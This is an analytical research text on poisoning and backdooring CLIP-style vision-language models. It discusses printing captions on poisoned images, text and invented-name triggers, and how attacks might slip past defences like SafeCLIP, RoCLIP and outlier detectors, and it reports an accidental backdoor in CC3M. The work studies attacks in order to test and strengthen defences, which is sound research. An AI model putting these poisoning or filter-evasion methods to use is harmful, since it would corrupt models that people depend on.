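When a photograph of a cat is paired with the caption "a dog on a lawn", the model can bring their two vectors together during training by changing how it represents either the photograph or the caption. The attacker wants the photograph's vector to change. Carlini and Terzis therefore gave their picture many different captions, because changing one picture's vector is easier than changing the vectors of many captions.

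If the caption is printed on the photograph, the model can match the caption to the lettering instead of to the cat. It also learns to do this from ordinary book covers and posters. The loss for this pair is then low, so training on it does little to make the model connect the cat with dogs.

Bleeker (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, tested a similar situation by adding artificial cues to image-text data. Contrastive models trained on this data mainly learned the cues, whether they were trained from scratch or only fine-tuned. Similarly, Lin and colleagues' models recognised almost nothing in ImageNet after training on images that contained their whole captions. In both cases, much or all of the training data contained the shortcut, whereas an attacker would supply only a tiny part of the data.

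The main evidence on the other side is the T-MARS experiment, in which a picture that matched its caption was about as useful for training with the caption printed on it as without. But those models may not have learned to read. Thousands of other dog photographs also teach the model what dogs look like, whereas no similar pairs support the mislabelled cat, and every correctly captioned cat contradicts its label.

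The effect may also depend on when the model learns to read printed captions. Carlini and Terzis trained for 30 epochs (passes through the data), or about 90 million samples. Park and colleagues' models began to read captions only at around 200 million. If CC3M models are similar, a 90-million-sample run would end before they could use the printed caption, and the poison should work normally. In a longer run, the model might first link the cat to dogs, then lose the link as it learned to read. This is an inference, since neither study trained on mislabelled images with their captions printed on them and then tested the original pictures.

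### Three things an attacker might want

If the attacker wants the model to misclassify one picture, a match between lettering and caption doesn't help, because the picture will have no writing on it when the model classifies it. Bleeker's result suggests that writing the caption on the training image would weaken this attack. The T-MARS result supports the opposite view, but it is weaker evidence because it measured how well models learned whole classes from correct pictures, not whether they memorised a wrong label for one.

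The weakening may not be complete, because the same cat appears in all the planted pairs. The cat therefore also predicts a caption about dogs, and the model could learn both cues. If the attacker can also write on the picture at test time, poisoning may be unnecessary, because misleading words in an image often change the output of ordinary CLIP models.

A second aim is to make written words a trigger. *Perturb and Recover* (2024), a paper on removing backdoors from CLIP, lists text alongside patches as something an attacker could add to images. The shortcut would help this attacker, because the attack depends on the model linking lettering to a caption. But if the trigger is the word "dog" and the target is dogs, the model already learns that link from the rendered-caption pairs in LAION-2B, so adding a few hundred more would probably change nothing.

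A new backdoor would need lettering unrelated to the target, such as an invented name that makes the model classify an image as a dog. That lettering wouldn't match the caption, so it wouldn't raise the CLIP score. The attacker could print both the name and the caption in the image, but then the model could match the image to its caption using the printed caption alone, without learning to associate the name with dogs.

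*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* tests an attack that pastes a trigger patch only onto correctly captioned images whose captions already mention bananas, so the model can match caption to picture without using the patch. With ResNet-50, this attack poisoned 0.07% of the data and succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 0.01% and 100% for mislabelled images. With ViT-B/16, it succeeded only 19% of the time. A trigger seems harder to plant when something else in the image matches the caption, and a printed caption could have the same effect. By that analogy, an attacker targeting ResNet-50 would need about seven times as much poisoned data, slightly less than the ninefold gain in our invented example.

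The third aim is to make the model worse in general. The T-MARS experiment bears directly on this one, and there an unrelated image did about the same harm with or without its caption printed on it. Writing would therefore help the attacker by getting more useless pairs through the filter. The effect would still be tiny at the rates in the table. At the earlier estimate for ResNet-50 of about 9 points of ImageNet accuracy per doubling of the useful data, replacing 0.01% of the useful pairs would cost

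9.05 × log₂(1/0.9999) ≈ 0.001 points

Ordinary web pages already supply far more pairs with little useful visual content than an attacker could.

### Defences that compare images with captions

Several defences are designed to stop the model from learning planted pairs during training. Like CLIP-score filtering, they rely on the similarity between image and caption, but they calculate it with the model being trained.

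Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, describe a method called SafeCLIP. It would treat the cat captioned "a dog on a lawn" as follows:

1. For five epochs, the model trains on images and captions separately. The photograph moves towards other cats, and the caption towards other captions about dogs.
2. The model trains once on all the image-caption pairs, at a hundredth of the usual learning rate. This loosely connects cat pictures with cat captions and dog pictures with dog captions, but should leave the mislabelled pair far apart.
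3. The program calculates every pair's cosine similarity and fits two overlapping bell curves to the results. Pairs with more than a 90% probability of belonging to the higher curve enter a "safe" set, and the rest go into a "risky" set.
4. The model trains on the safe pairs in the normal way, using randomly altered copies. It continues to train on the risky images and captions separately.
5. After each epoch, the program scores the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the data.

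In a dataset of one million pairs, SafeCLIP's first safe set contained 11.4% of the data. Planted pairs made up 0.000375% of that set, compared with 0.05% of the whole dataset. Targeted poisoning succeeded for 15 of 16 pictures with ordinary training and for none with SafeCLIP, which produced a model about as accurate as ordinary CLIP. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, however, SafeCLIP could not separate most of the planted pairs from the clean ones.

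The same team's earlier method, RoCLIP, replaces captions instead of sorting pairs (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023, *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*). It keeps a changing pool of random captions. Every second or third epoch, the model trains on each image with the most similar caption in the pool instead of the image's own, so the cat image should get a caption about cats.

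*Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that also chooses a new caption from a pool, but does so by comparing parts of the image with individual words. It uses optimal transport to find the best overall match between all the parts and all the words. When 0.5% of one million pairs were poisoned, targeted attacks succeeded 56% of the time against RoCLIP, 6% against SafeCLIP and never against the new method. The matching takes more computation, which could be a problem for very large datasets.

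These methods might accept the wrong pairs if an image's similarity to a caption comes from words printed in the image. Once a model has learned to recognize printed words, the caption RoCLIP finds closest to our picture of a cat with "dog" printed on it could be another caption about dogs, which would restore the link RoCLIP is meant to break. Optimal transport might do better because it also has to match the parts of the image that show the cat, but the printed word could still make a dog caption the best available match.

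SafeCLIP first sorts the pairs early in training, when a model trained on a small dataset probably can't yet read text in images. The cat image would therefore go into the risky set, but it could move to the safe set later, as the model learned to read from other images. On a dataset of 400 million pairs, the single pass in step 2 might already be long enough for the model to start reading, although the low learning rate could delay this.

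These are predictions, because the tests of RoCLIP and SafeCLIP did not include captions written in the image. They used mislabelled pictures, patches, faint overlays and slight distortions. The RoCLIP tests also included mislabelled pairs from similar categories, such as cats and dogs, which is a different way to make a false caption seem plausible.

The closest SafeCLIP test used patched images with correct captions. SafeCLIP put 94.5% of them in the risky set, and the attack failed. But the separation was weak. At that stage SafeCLIP puts almost 89% of all pairs in the risky set, so the patched images entered the safe set about half as often as ordinary pairs. If a caption written in a mislabelled image raised its similarity, the image might enter the safe set at a comparable rate.

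Even a filter that removes most of the planted pairs may not stop the attack. Yang and colleagues also tried discarding the pairs with the lowest similarity after one epoch. They knew which pairs were poisoned and set the threshold to remove 75% or 85% of them, which also removed 16% or 23% of the clean data. More than half of the targeted attacks still succeeded. With 50 planted pairs for each picture, removing 85% would leave seven or eight.

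*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, an independent test of the two older methods, also found less favourable results. Both methods almost eliminated the patch backdoor, but targeted poisoning still succeeded against both. The reported 100% success rate seems to come from only one target picture, so it is weak evidence of how often the attack succeeds. Yang and colleagues' zero successes in 16 attempts are also inconclusive, since the true success rate could still be up to about 17%. Three subtler triggers still worked more than half the time against SafeCLIP.

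Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ToxicTextCLIP*, report that attackers can also get past these defences through the wording of the captions.

### Looking for outliers, and finding a birthday cake

The same detection study proposes removing planted pairs before the final training run. Its method first trains a CLIP model on the untrusted data, then compares each image's vector with a random batch of others to measure how isolated the image is from its nearest neighbours.

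Images with the same trigger end up close to one another and far from everything else. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch of 2,048 contains an average of only 0.2 poisoned images, so a poisoned image's nearest neighbours in the batch are almost always distant clean images. With ResNet-50, a detection method that uses this distance ranked a patched image as more suspicious than a clean one in 99.86% of comparisons. Removing the most suspicious 10% of CC3M and retraining reduced the patch's success rate from 100% to zero, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 17.0% to 16.2%.

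A poisoned image with its caption written on it might be harder to find this way. Posters, covers and slogans are common in LAION, and a poisoned image that the model groups with them will not look isolated. The study did not test this kind of poison. Its method worked less well when captions were correct, particularly with ViT-B/16, where it ranked the poisoned image higher in only about 71% of comparisons.

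*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* reports that its detector, run on CC3M without any added poison, found a group of similar images with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". The paper counts 798 of these in the dataset, or about 0.03%, which is a larger share than the patch attack needed.

To test whether models had learned the cake as a trigger, the researchers adjusted one of the cake images until pasting it onto other images moved those images' vectors towards the cake caption. They then pasted the resulting pattern onto ImageNet photographs. Their own CC3M model matched 92% of these photographs to the cake caption, and an OpenCLIP model trained on CC12M matched 99%.

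An optimised pattern can sometimes fool a model that has no backdoor. As a check, the researchers made patterns for "great white shark" in the same way, which worked on only 45% and 13% of photographs. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the shark patterns started from random pixels and the cake pattern from a cake. The researchers also counted the 798 images in CC3M, so the link to the CC12M model is less direct. Still, the large difference makes it likely that repetition had created a backdoor.

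There was no sign of an attacker. Websites had probably reused a set of stock images with the same caption. Such copies could also get into a dataset like LAION-400M if they matched their caption well enough. A product picture or poster that appears on hundreds of sites could therefore become a trigger by accident, whether or not it has writing on it.

### The same poison with and without its caption

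To find out whether writing the caption into the image helps an attacker overall, researchers would have to put the same poisoned pairs through a real filter and then train a model on the data that passes. They could do this in a private copy of CommonPool.

Researchers could start with the scoring test proposed earlier, using a few hundred pictures, each with a set of false captions. Each planted pair would again have three versions: one without writing, one with its caption printed on the image, and one with unrelated words in the same place.

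The researchers would then train one model for each version on the pairs that passed the filter. This would show the combined effect of how many pairs passed and how strongly each one affected training. In a second set of runs, they would include equal numbers of each version regardless of score, so any difference between those models would come from how strongly each pair affected training.

The training runs would have to be long enough for the models to learn to read text in images, which CommonPool's 1.28-billion-pair size would allow. Many target pictures could share one run, but backdoors would need separate runs with an invented name as the trigger.

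Each model would then classify the original pictures without writing, other pictures with the trigger printed on them, and ordinary ImageNet photographs. A model trained on unpoisoned data would have to classify the same images for comparison. Repeating the runs with SafeCLIP, and with a filter that masks text before scoring, would show whether either defence still worked when the false caption was written in the image.
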